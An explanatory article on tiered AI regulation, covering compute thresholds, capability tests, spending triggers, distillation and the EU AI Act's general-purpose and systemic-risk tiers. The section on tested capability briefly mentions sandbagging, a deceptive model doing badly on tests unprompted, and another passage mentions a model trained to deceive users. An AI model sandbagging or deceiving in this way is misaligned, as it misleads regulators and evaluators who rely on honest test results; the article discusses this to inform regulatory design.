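# Tiered AI regulation: strict duties for frontier developers and baseline rules for every model

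## What is tiered AI regulation, and why combine two kinds of rule?

Tiered AI regulation places the strictest legal duties on the companies that build the most capable models, known as the frontier tier, and lighter baseline rules on other developers and users. Depending on the proposal, frontier companies may have to obtain a licence, undergo outside audits, or file a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use). Some baseline rules cover every model, while others apply only when a model can do a specified thing (a capability-triggered duty) or when someone puts it to a specified use (a use-triggered duty). The European Union, California and New York already have laws for the frontier tier, and the United Kingdom has debated one.

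The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a separate legal category for the most advanced systems as one of the few concrete proposals on which industry and government have mostly agreed. They agree less on how to define the category, and a top tier alone does not settle how the law should treat less advanced systems.

### How developers build, adapt and copy models

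An AI model of the current kind is a program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers, its weights or parameters. Nobody writes these numbers by hand. During training the model works through examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. Every adjustment takes arithmetic, and training compute is the total amount of it, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of them a single calculation such as a multiplication. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, likens compute to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. The totals are enormous: 10^26 FLOP is a one followed by 26 zeros, and 10^25 is a tenth of that. (The EU's law uses the smaller figure as a threshold, California's the larger.)

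Most of this arithmetic has traditionally gone into pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns broad knowledge from text, images and other data. Pre-training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*), and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. Sexton counted seven in May 2026, each from a different company, but any such list goes out of date quickly.

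Building on somebody else's model takes far less compute than training one from scratch. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model, for example to read X-rays or to stop refusing dangerous requests. Distillation trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", and the student gains much of the teacher's ability. One early student, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capability with 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). The 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Developers can also get better results from a finished model by raising its inference compute, the computation it uses to answer.

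Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and gives users access through an app or a programming interface, so it can fix a fault for everyone or cut off someone who misuses the model. A developer that releases the weights can't reliably do either. Bengio and colleagues call such releases irreversible because copies remain on other sites and private machines after the developer withdraws the original.

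### Regulating only the leading developers

One approach is to put duties only on the handful of companies at the frontier and leave everyone else to existing law. This is practical because, for a given type of model, training compute correlates strongly with capability and regulators can measure it fairly easily. A rule aimed at models that cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars also exempts small firms without a special clause, as *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, points out. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need scarce chips and a great deal of electricity. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that "scaling laws", the regular relationship between compute and performance, have let governments roughly predict what the next large model will be able to do.

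Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the fullest case in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, and they aim the rules at companies rather than individual models. They count five to ten relevant firms in the United States. They argue that some of the worst risks arise inside those firms and never appear in a product: a spy steals a valuable training method, an employee sabotages a security system, or a company quietly relies on a flawed model to monitor its own research. They compare frontier developers to banks, where a process failure can make a safe product risky overnight, unlike a medicine, which seldom changes that way once shipped. Government also has few people who understand the technology, so it makes sense for them to focus on a few large companies. Because nobody yet knows which dangerous abilities will emerge or how to measure them, much of the value of regulation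 comes from requiring the companies closest to the problem to investigate and disclose what they find.

But capabilities spread beyond the companies that first develop them. A second developer can train a comparable model more cheaply a few years later, or distil or download one. If a model well behind the frontier can help someone build a biological weapon, it is dangerous even if its maker is small. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this objection. They think frontier rules would still be necessary if dangerous models were cheap, but not sufficient. They write that "we do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate the models behind the frontier.

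### Regulating a capability wherever it appears

The other pure approach attaches duties to a model's dangerous abilities, whatever the developer's size or budget. If a model can find and exploit flaws in power-station software, the same rule applies to whoever made it. Because the rule depends on what a model can do, it needs no rewriting when training becomes cheaper, and a developer cannot escape it by using a smaller model. It can also cover specialised tools that fall far below a frontier threshold. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) notes that AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what OpenAI's language model GPT-3 used. The paper also raises the possibility that similar biological design tools could help with weapons.

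But somebody has to test whether a model has the ability, and good tests take expertise. A frontier company can afford a team for this, but for a two-person start-up that has fine-tuned a downloaded model, the tests could easily cost more than the model did. The regulator would also struggle to oversee testing by thousands of developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan also worry that if the law applies only once a developer knows of a dangerous property, the developer has a reason not to look for one.

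Their main example of a broad rule reaching too far is a Texas bill, HB 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments wherever AI materially affected access to jobs, loans, healthcare and the like. On their reading, an employer might have had to write an assessment just to advertise a vacancy on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. The bill is imperfect evidence against capability-triggered duties, because it concerned discrimination, tied its duties to how AI was used, and exempted corporate users that counted as small businesses. A rule confined to, say, help with biological weapons would affect far fewer people. Still, the example shows how easily a loosely worded trigger can cover ordinary activity.

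Enforcement is the harder problem. Barnett (2026) stresses in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running a copy takes only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. Once copies have spread, a regulator can still write rules for the people who hold them, but it cannot find most of those people. Bengio and colleagues observe that it is also unclear who should be held responsible for the harm when a stranger modifies an open-weight model for a bad purpose.

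### Why falling costs force the issue

If dangerous capabilities stayed expensive, regulating the leading developers would be enough. They do not stay expensive, and the clearest account of what follows comes from Pilz and colleagues. Their model has two steps. Better hardware turns each dollar into more calculations, and better algorithms turn each calculation into more performance. Written out,

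performance = f_a(f_h(investment)),

where f_h converts money into compute and f_a converts compute into performance. Both functions rise over time. The combined gain can be dramatic: training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

Rising efficiency has two effects, with different implications for regulation. The first, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, is that a given level of performance takes less investment to reach, so more developers can reach it. The second, the performance effect, is that a given investment buys better performance for every developer, including the richest. They give the example of a large company, a mid-sized one and an individual, none of whom can yet reach some "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the large company gets there first, then the mid-sized company, and eventually the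 individual. By then the large company has moved on to abilities that nobody else has. So dangerous capabilities tend to appear first among the biggest spenders and spread afterwards.

Suppose that training a model with a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP today, and that efficiency gains cut the compute needed by two-thirds each year. After about 2.1 years (log 10 / log 3), the same capability would take 10^25 FLOP, so a developer with a tenth of the original compute could train the model. After another 2.1 years, a developer with a hundredth could.

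After those first 2.1 years, a leader that still trains with 10^26 FLOP gets the capability that would have taken 10^27 FLOP at the start. But compute in the largest training runs has also grown by about 4.5 times a year since 2010, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). At that pace, the leader would be using roughly 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP by the time the old capability required only 10^25 FLOP.

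*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that, at a threefold yearly gain, a model that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 two years later. It also estimates that hardware gives about 1.3 times as much computation per dollar each year as the year before. Together, these rates cut the dollar cost of the same model tenfold in about 1.7 years.

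A threefold gain is a common assumption, but it may well be too slow. Epoch AI gives a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold, and describes the evidence as shoddy. At the top end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, arrives at its figure by weighting capability levels subjectively. The choice of rate matters a great deal to anyone drafting a law:

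| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time for the requirement to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP | Basis for the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3.3 years | Low end of Epoch AI's range |
| 3× | 2.1 years | Assumption in the example |
| 10× | 1 year | Epoch AI's best guess |
| 60× | About 7 months | MIRI's high estimate |

At any of these rates, a legal compute threshold set exactly where a capability first appears starts to miss new models with that capability almost immediately. Barnett concludes that compute thresholds have to fall over time. They can only fall so far, however, because a threshold low enough to cover a dangerous model trained on a single consumer chip would be nearly unenforceable.

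Small developers may not get the full gain, however. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more at larger scale: the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. In its experiments, the transformer beat an older design by 6.3 times at 10^15 FLOP and by 26 times at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern holds, a hobbyist benefits less from a published idea than a large laboratory does. But the paper extrapolates a long way, from experiments that stopped at 10^18 FLOP to conclusions about scales up to 10^23. The pattern also offers no protection against copying, because someone who downloads a model's weights avoids the cost of training it.

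### How long the leaders stay ahead

The case for a permanent frontier tier depends on the performance effect. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that this effect will last. It compares a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with one that multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year. The gap in prediction error between their models widens at first and then shrinks, even though the gap in spending keeps growing. This happens because extra compute brings diminishing returns. In the paper's formula, ten times more compute removes only about 30% of the error that training can still remove.

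If they are right, the frontier tier slowly loses its purpose and baseline rules have to do more of the regulating. But the calculation assumes that models learn from a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues are uncertain whether it holds for later stages of training, in which models learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves, and much recent progress has come from those stages. Their comparison of models by size was also inconclusive. It seems too early to plan on the leading developers losing their lead.

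Pilz and colleagues claim only that frontier oversight addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time". That time lasts from when a leading company discovers a dangerous ability until irresponsible actors get it. Governments can use it to fix vulnerable software, for example, or to make DNA suppliers screen their orders, provided that the leading companies test for such abilities and share what they find. Some abilities may favour the attacker so heavily that no preparation is enough. For those, Pilz and colleagues would consider restricting development or release, while Barnett would preserve governments' ability to prevent such models from being trained at all, because containing a finished model is much harder. Combining two kinds of rule therefore rests partly on the assumption that society can adapt to most of the abilities that spread.

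Any line legislators draw between the tiers will be rough. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and want governments to be able to change both what the thresholds measure and where they are set. The frontier tier deals with new capabilities while only a few companies have them, and requires those companies to look for dangers, report them and guard their models. Baseline rules deal with capabilities that have spread. They bind anyone who builds, modifies or uses the models concerned, and they have to be light enough for a small developer to follow.

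## What can decide which tier a model or developer falls into?

A law with two tiers needs a trigger, the fact that brings a model or developer under a duty. Most triggers are thresholds, meaning that stricter duties apply when a measured quantity exceeds a number set in the law. Legislators use thresholds in many fields. American banks, for example, face closer supervision by the Federal Reserve once they hold $250 billion in assets.

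A threshold can cover models that pose little danger (over-inclusion), so that their developers pay for reports and audits that protect nobody, or it can miss dangerous models (under-inclusion). Even a well-placed threshold has a cliff effect, in which duties jump suddenly at the line even though, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, most risks vary continuously. If the strictest rules start at $500 million in revenue, a start-up that earns $490 million may put off its next big contract to stay below the threshold.

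### Four kinds of threshold

In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues sort the possible thresholds into four groups. Developer-level thresholds depend on the company, such as its number of employees. American workplace-safety rules, for example, exempt firms with ten or fewer workers from keeping certain injury records. Cost-level thresholds depend on the resources that went into a model, such as compute or money. Model-level thresholds depend on how the model performs in tests, much as laboratories test children's products for lead. Impact-level thresholds depend on how many people use a model and for what. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, singles out online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

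Designation works differently. A regulator weighs several kinds of evidence and places a particular model or developer in a tier by decision.

The report's default advice is to match the trigger to the purpose of the rule. A legislator who wants to spare start-ups can use revenue, and one who worries about hacking can use a test of the model's hacking ability. But some quantities only become known after a model is on the market, some are hard to measure, and some are invisible to outsiders. The last problem is easy to underestimate. An earlier AI rule in New York let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them, and few showed any sign of complying.

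### Training compute

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a chunk of text, on average a little shorter than a word. A model performs about two operations per parameter to process each token, a multiplication and an addition. Training takes about four more per parameter to work out how each parameter should change. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is over the EU's threshold of 10^25 and about a third of California's 10^26.

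A developer chooses both numbers when it plans the training run, so it knows whether it will cross the threshold before paying for the run. Outsiders can check the result from the hardware. A cloud company, for example, can count chips and hours without seeing the model's design or data. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100 processor performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed, so 10,000 of them would need about a year to reach 10^26.

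The estimate depends on the rules for what to count. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only some of their parameters. Suppose a model has 1 trillion parameters, uses 100 billion of them for any one token, and is trained on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 9 × 10^24 FLOP for the active parameters and 9 × 10^25 for all of them, and the EU's threshold lies between the two. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, complained that no policy of the time specified which parameters to count.

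Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask whether the law should count the compute used to generate artificial training data, and how it should treat a training run that fails halfway and restarts from a saved copy, or a model that keeps learning after release. American states could answer these questions differently, which would put the same model in the frontier tier in one state and outside it in another.

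Even a perfect count of the compute used to train a model is a poor guide to how the model behaves. Hooker observes that a compute threshold treats two models alike even if one developer trained its model to refuse dangerous requests and the other did not.

### Tested capability

Test results are closer to what legislators care about. Evaluators run standard sets of questions (benchmarks) or have experts probe the model for a particular dangerous skill (red-teaming). The developer usually runs these tests itself, sometimes with a government institute or an outside firm. Partial results may come during training, but firm results come only after it ends, too late to trigger duties about how to guard or conduct the training run.

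Heim and Koessler list the ways in which tests mislead. Small changes in the wording of a question can change the answer a lot. A good result shows that a model has a skill, but a bad one may only show that the evaluators didn't find the right prompt, so tests tend towards under-inclusion. A company can also choose favourable tests or make its model do badly on purpose, and a deceptive model might do the same without being told to. (Researchers call this sandbagging.)

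The choice of measure matters even when everyone is honest. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, 2026) shows mathematically that models built on small budgets eventually catch up with the leaders on any bounded measure, such as a percentage score, while the leaders' advantage keeps growing on some unbounded measures. A law that covers models "as capable as the best" could therefore cover many models or only a few, depending on which kind of measure the regulator picks.

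Heim and Koessler also consider "effective compute", which adjusts training compute for better algorithms. If older algorithms would have needed four times the compute to match a model's performance, the model counts as having used four times the compute. Someone still has to choose the test used to compare performance, so this measure shares the problems of testing. Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to use it yet.

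### Revenue, staff and research spending

Facts about the company, such as its revenue and spending, are the easiest to establish because accountants already record them. A company also knows roughly which tier it would fall into before it trains a model.

Headcount is a poor basis for assigning developers to tiers. Bommasani and colleagues note that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were fairly small by that measure in 2025, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek had built highly influential models with a small organisation. A supermarket chain that is only trying out AI, by contrast, has a huge staff. Revenue has a similar flaw because it doesn't separate AI from a company's other business. It also lags behind the technology, since a start-up can raise billions from investors and train a leading model before it sells anything.

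Research spending avoids some of these problems, and Ball and Ramakrishnan base their proposal on it. Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. It would cover an AI company with that much spending and no customers, but not the supermarket chain.

### The case for regulating the company instead of the model

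Ball and Ramakrishnan arrive at this trigger by rejecting the two more familiar ones. They argue against use-based rules because some dangers are already in the model before anyone uses it. If training has produced a model that deceives people, its users cannot detect this, and some of them may be its victims. Use-based rules would also require legislators to foresee the dangerous uses of a technology whose uses are still emerging.

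Their case against model-based rules starts with OpenAI's release of o1 in September 2024. The company had trained o1 to reason at length before answering, while most people had expected its next leading model to be a much larger one. o1 beat other leading models in mathematics and coding, and it did better the longer it reasoned. A much smaller version, o1-mini, also outperformed many frontier models at these tasks, though it almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP in training. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding.

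They also doubt that "the model" is the right thing to regulate. A company might run hundreds of small models together. It might also have one model that is a skilled autonomous agent but has no knowledge of pathogens, and a weaker one that has extensive knowledge of them, which pose a serious risk only when they work together. It is also hard to say when a repeatedly updated model becomes a new one that needs a new report. Under their approach this hardly matters, because the company reports at regular intervals on whatever it has found in any of its systems, and in between if it makes a major decision.

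A company could try to avoid the spending trigger by splitting itself into subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan aren't very worried about this, and they seem right, because banking and labour law already have tests for firms under common control, and there are so few companies at the frontier that a sudden split would be obvious.

The small firm is a much bigger problem. If 15 people with a budget of $20 million fine-tuned a downloaded model until it could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, the frontier rules wouldn't apply, because the firm would have spent only 2% of the trigger amount. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a separate regime for such firms if there are few enough of them. Otherwise, they suggest heavy public investment in defences, possibly with restrictions on who may hold or use such models, though they doubt the restrictions would work without close cooperation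 between countries.

Their sample wording has another gap, because it counts only research aimed at models that can perform "a wide range of intellectual tasks". A drug company could spend $2 billion on a model that only designs proteins and stay outside the law. They excluded specialised systems deliberately, but this means a spending trigger can't be the only one. It works well for finding companies whose internal conduct deserves scrutiny, but poorly for finding dangerous models.

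### Reach and designation

Reach is the number of users or customers a model has, or the number of important decisions that depend on it. EU law lists 10,000 registered business users as one sign of a large impact. These numbers are known only after release. The developer of a closed model can supply them from its own records, but nobody has a reliable count for an open-weight model because people run copies on their own machines.

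This trigger suits harms that grow with use, such as a fault that breaks thousands of businesses' software on the same day. It works poorly for rare catastrophes, since a single user may be enough to cause one. It also misses models that a company uses only internally, for example to trade on financial markets or do research.

Designation lets a regulator consider all these facts and others that the statute's drafters didn't anticipate. The EU's criteria include parameter count, training data, test results and number of users, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the regulator to a model that the compute threshold misses. But a developer can't be sure in advance how the regulator will decide, and the regulator has to hear about a model before it can act. Designation will probably come after release, which is late for a closed model and may be too late for an open one.

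### Where the triggers disagree

Three invented models show how much depends on the choice.

Giant is a general model with 2 trillion parameters. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Its developer earns $5 billion a year, spends $3 billion on AI research and has 50,000 business customers.

Student is a model distilled from Giant, and it has Giant's abilities, including the ability to break into computer systems. A start-up of 40 people trains it with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and sells it to 2,000 businesses.

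Helix is a 3-billion-parameter model from a university spin-off with 12 staff. Training it on 1 trillion tokens of genetic and protein data takes 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP. It can't write an email, but it is very good at redesigning toxins, which neither Giant nor Student can do.

Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting chips for 10^25 FLOP of training cost about $7 million. At that rate, the final training runs would cost about $170 million for Giant, $4 million for Student and $13,000 for Helix.

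| Trigger | Giant | Student | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above 10^25 FLOP | Covered | Depends on what counts | Missed |
| Training compute above 10^26 FLOP | Covered | Missed | Missed |
| Test of hacking ability | Covered | Covered | Missed |
| Test of toxin design | Missed | Missed | Covered |
| Revenue above $500 million | Covered | Missed | Missed |
| AI research spending above $1 billion | Covered | Missed | Missed |
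| At least 10,000 business users | Covered after release | Missed | Missed |
| Designation | Possible | Possible | Possible only if the law extends to specialised models |

Student's entry in the first row depends on whether its total includes the compute used to generate artificial training data. The preamble to the EU's AI Act suggests including it. If Giant generated 2 trillion of Student's 10 trillion training tokens, at two operations per parameter for each token, that adds 8 × 10^24 FLOP. This brings Student's total to 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold.

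Helix is harder to bring into the strict tier because biological tools generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general models, according to Heim and Koessler. A compute threshold low enough to include Helix would also cover many laboratories with harmless models. Only a test for the specific danger would identify it, and someone has to think to run that test on a model from a 12-person firm.

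Giant is covered almost everywhere, but if its developer removed its hacking ability, only the result of the hacking test would change. The compute, revenue and spending triggers would apply as before, which would be over-inclusive if the model were now harmless.

### Compute as a first filter

Compute remains the most common trigger despite these faults. Heim and Koessler defend it, but only for a more limited role. They say that compute correlates with a model's prediction error, the error with its abilities, and its abilities with risk. These correlations are loose, so compute is a very crude guide to risk. But it is easy to measure early, and it is also hard to cheat on, because a developer that cuts compute without improving its methods gets a weaker model.

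They conclude that compute should decide which models get a closer look, and that tests should then decide which safeguards a model needs. Their general rule is that the cruder the trigger, the lighter and more reversible the duty. A developer that crossed the compute threshold would have to notify the government, test the model and take a few precautions. It could drop the precautions if the tests found nothing. This also reduces the cliff effect, since a start-up has little reason to fear the threshold if crossing it mainly means paperwork and testing.

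*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also argues that compute should not set the conditions under which a risky activity may go ahead. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that, at least until governments can evaluate risks well themselves, a rough trigger is good enough for a duty merely to register a model, because that duty does so little harm.

Hooker, who then headed the research lab of the language model developer Cohere, thinks even this relies too much on compute. She points out that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Small models were also overtaking large ones. Between 2022 and 2024, the best score on a public leaderboard among models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77%. Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat Falcon 180B, with 180 billion.

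That last comparison is a little unfair to compute thresholds, because training compute depends on the number of training tokens as well as parameters. The developers reported about 15 trillion tokens for the Llama model and 3.5 trillion for Falcon, which gives roughly 7 × 10^23 and 4 × 10^24 FLOP, respectively. Falcon had more than twenty times as many parameters but used only about five times as much compute, and the Llama model still did better.

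Her best example is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which set a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The model xTrimoPGLM had already used about six times that much compute and did not appear much riskier than its predecessors. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data under half of the total. Hooker would replace fixed numbers with a threshold that adjusts each year to cover a set percentile of new models, and would combine several measures in an index of risk. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a primer for policymakers, gives similar advice. A percentile threshold would keep the frontier tier from expanding, but it would cover the same share of each year's models whether many of them were dangerous or none were.

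Later events have supported her side more than the other. Heim and Koessler expected improvements made after the main training run to help large and small models alike, so that small models would rarely overtake large ones. o1-mini, released a few months later, was at least a partial counterexample. They also advised regulators to count only the compute used in the main run, partly because later training usually added about 1%. By mid-2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers put later training's share of compute at 10 to 20% and expected it to rise. Caputo (2025) saw growing evidence that the main run was ceasing to drive progress, which would weaken the first link in the chain.

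Hooker's complaint that no deployed model met the American threshold of 10^26 is now out of date, though. xAI's Grok 3 passed it in February 2025, according to Maldonado in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. The worry now is that a fixed threshold will cover more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 81 models will exceed 10^26 by the end of 2028. The federal government has rescinded the executive order, including its biology threshold, but California, New York and Illinois have all put 10^26 into law. Maldonado would rather have Congress order a regularly updated definition based on dangerous capabilities.

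Researchers now disagree less about compute thresholds. *Beyond Training* (September 2026) still calls them a useful way to pick out models for attention during training, but says they cannot govern what happens afterwards. Bommasani and colleagues also accept compute as a first screen, if governments use it at all, but not on its own.

However, a first filter corrects only one of the two errors. If Giant is harmless, later tests can release it from further duties. Student and Helix may never reach those tests, because nothing has drawn attention to them. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that some low-compute models could be dangerous, and leave them partly to other laws. A tiered system therefore needs a way to bring in models below the line. Sexton notes that EU regulators can designate such a model because of its capabilities, while the laws in California and New York don't explicitly provide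 for this.

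## How does the EU AI Act divide general-purpose models into tiers?

The EU AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, has a lower tier for every general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The upper tier is for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, for example to public health or security, that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models. The EU identifies systemic-risk models first by their training compute and can designate others that this test misses. The duties fall on a model's provider, usually the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. They apply wherever the company is based and whether or not it charges for the model.

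The European Commission, the EU's executive branch, enforces these rules through its AI Office. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide much of the practical detail. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so companies have good reason to follow them.

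### What counts as general-purpose

The Act's definition sets no numerical threshold, so the Commission uses a rule of thumb. It treats a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. That is roughly the compute needed to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data, about 17 trillion tokens by the formula in the previous section. The rule covers language generation because models can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason. The Commission's draft proposed a lower figure, which it dropped after deciding that its examples of smaller models, from academic groups and non-profits, were unrepresentative.

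The test has exceptions. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP to transcribe speech passes both parts, but isn't general-purpose if it can only do transcription well. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is still general-purpose if it is unusually versatile.

Helix, the invented toxin-design model from the previous section, falls outside both tiers. It used too little compute, it doesn't generate language, and it can do only one kind of work. The Commission couldn't designate it for the stricter tier either, because only general-purpose models can be designated.

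### The presumption above 10^25 FLOP

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model belongs in the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, but the developer can rebut this presumption by showing that the model lacks them.

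The capability test gets harder to meet as models improve, because the Commission says that "most advanced" doesn't refer to a fixed level. But the compute threshold stays at 10^25 until the Commission changes it. The Commission can do that without a new vote on the whole Act, and whether it should is now in dispute.

The Commission's counting rules address some of the questions that critics of compute thresholds have raised. A provider has to count the compute used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating artificial training data, even data it discards. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100. It can leave out the compute used for safety tests, for failed experiments that only taught its researchers something, for training the teacher model in distillation, and for generating publicly accessible artificial data.

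Student, the model distilled from Giant, shows how these rules can change a model's tier. In the previous section, Student's total was 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, including 8 × 10^24 for generating 2 trillion training tokens with Giant. If the start-up had instead generated 20 trillion tokens and kept the best tenth, the total would be 8.6 × 10^25. But if the training tokens had already been freely available online, the compute used to generate them would not count, and Student's total would be 6 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. The Commission excludes this compute because a developer may be unable to tell public artificial data from other public data. Still, it is odd that the same model can change tiers because somebody published its training text.

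Providers can estimate compute either from the model's design or from their use of chips. A chip-based estimate counts the operations that the hardware performs, so for a "mixture of experts" model it should count only the parameters that are active for each token. That would largely settle Hooker's complaint on this point, at least in the EU. Estimates need only be accurate to within 30%, so a provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used 1.04 × 10^25, slightly above the 10^25 threshold.

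### Notification and the right to rebut

Article 52 gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets the threshold, or after it becomes known that the model will. The Commission expects providers to estimate their compute before a large training run starts, so Giant's developer, which planned to use 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, would have to notify before training began. A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold has to keep monitoring the total, even after release, because later training also counts. The notification includes the estimated compute to two significant figures and explains how the provider calculated it.

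The provider can send arguments against the classification with its notification. The most promising argument is that the model is not, or will not be, among the most advanced. The provider has the burden of proof and should supply test results, or forecasts if the model doesn't exist yet, and ideally details of its design and training data. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold. A company that used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP inefficiently and got a mediocre model has a reasonable case, but Giant's developer would find it very hard to make one.

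Safeguards don't help a provider leave the upper tier. In the Commission's view, a model with strong safeguards still poses the underlying risk, and somebody has to keep checking that the safeguards work. Giant would stay in the upper tier even if its developer had trained it to refuse every request for help with hacking.

A provider that argues its model doesn't belong in the upper tier must still meet that tier's duties while the Commission decides. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties have applied since the model met the condition for that tier. If it accepts them, the duties end when the provider hears of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later.

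### Designation under Annex XIII

The Commission can designate a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the panel had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began in August.

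Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* lists seven criteria that the Commission has to consider. Three concern size: the number of parameters, the amount or quality of training data, and compute, which can be estimated from the cost, duration or energy use of training. The Commission also considers what kinds of input and output a model handles, including unusual ones such as biological sequences, and how it performs in evaluations, which can cover its autonomy and the tools it can use. The last two criteria are its reach among businesses and its number of registered end users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market, but this alone doesn't decide whether it is designated.

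If Student's compute came to only 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the Commission could still designate it because it has Giant's abilities, even though it has just 2,000 business customers. The upper-tier duties would apply to the start-up once it learned of the decision. If a provider crosses 10^25 FLOP and fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate its model too, but the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, and the provider risks a fine.

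A provider whose model was designated under Annex XIII can ask for reassessment six months after the decision. The request must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation, and if the Commission refuses, the provider must wait another six months before trying again. Article 52 gives this right only for models designated under Annex XIII, so it doesn't cover a model that entered the tier through the compute presumption and has since fallen far behind the leading models. This looks like a gap, because the test compares models with the best of their time.

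The European Commission's *Article 52*, in its current text, also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date. As of early December 2026, the Commission's pages show no such list and no designation of a model below the compute line. So nobody outside the Commission can yet judge how readily it would designate such a model, or how much evidence it would want first.

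### The duties in each tier

Article 53 contains the main duties for all general-purpose models. Article 54 adds a representative in the EU for providers based elsewhere, and Article 55 adds the safety duties of the upper tier. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes them, and they compare as follows:

| Duty | General-purpose model | The same, under a qualifying open-source licence | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
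|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the AI Office | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests | No | No | Yes |
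| Assess and reduce systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Track and report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Protect the model and its hardware from attack and theft | No | No | Yes |

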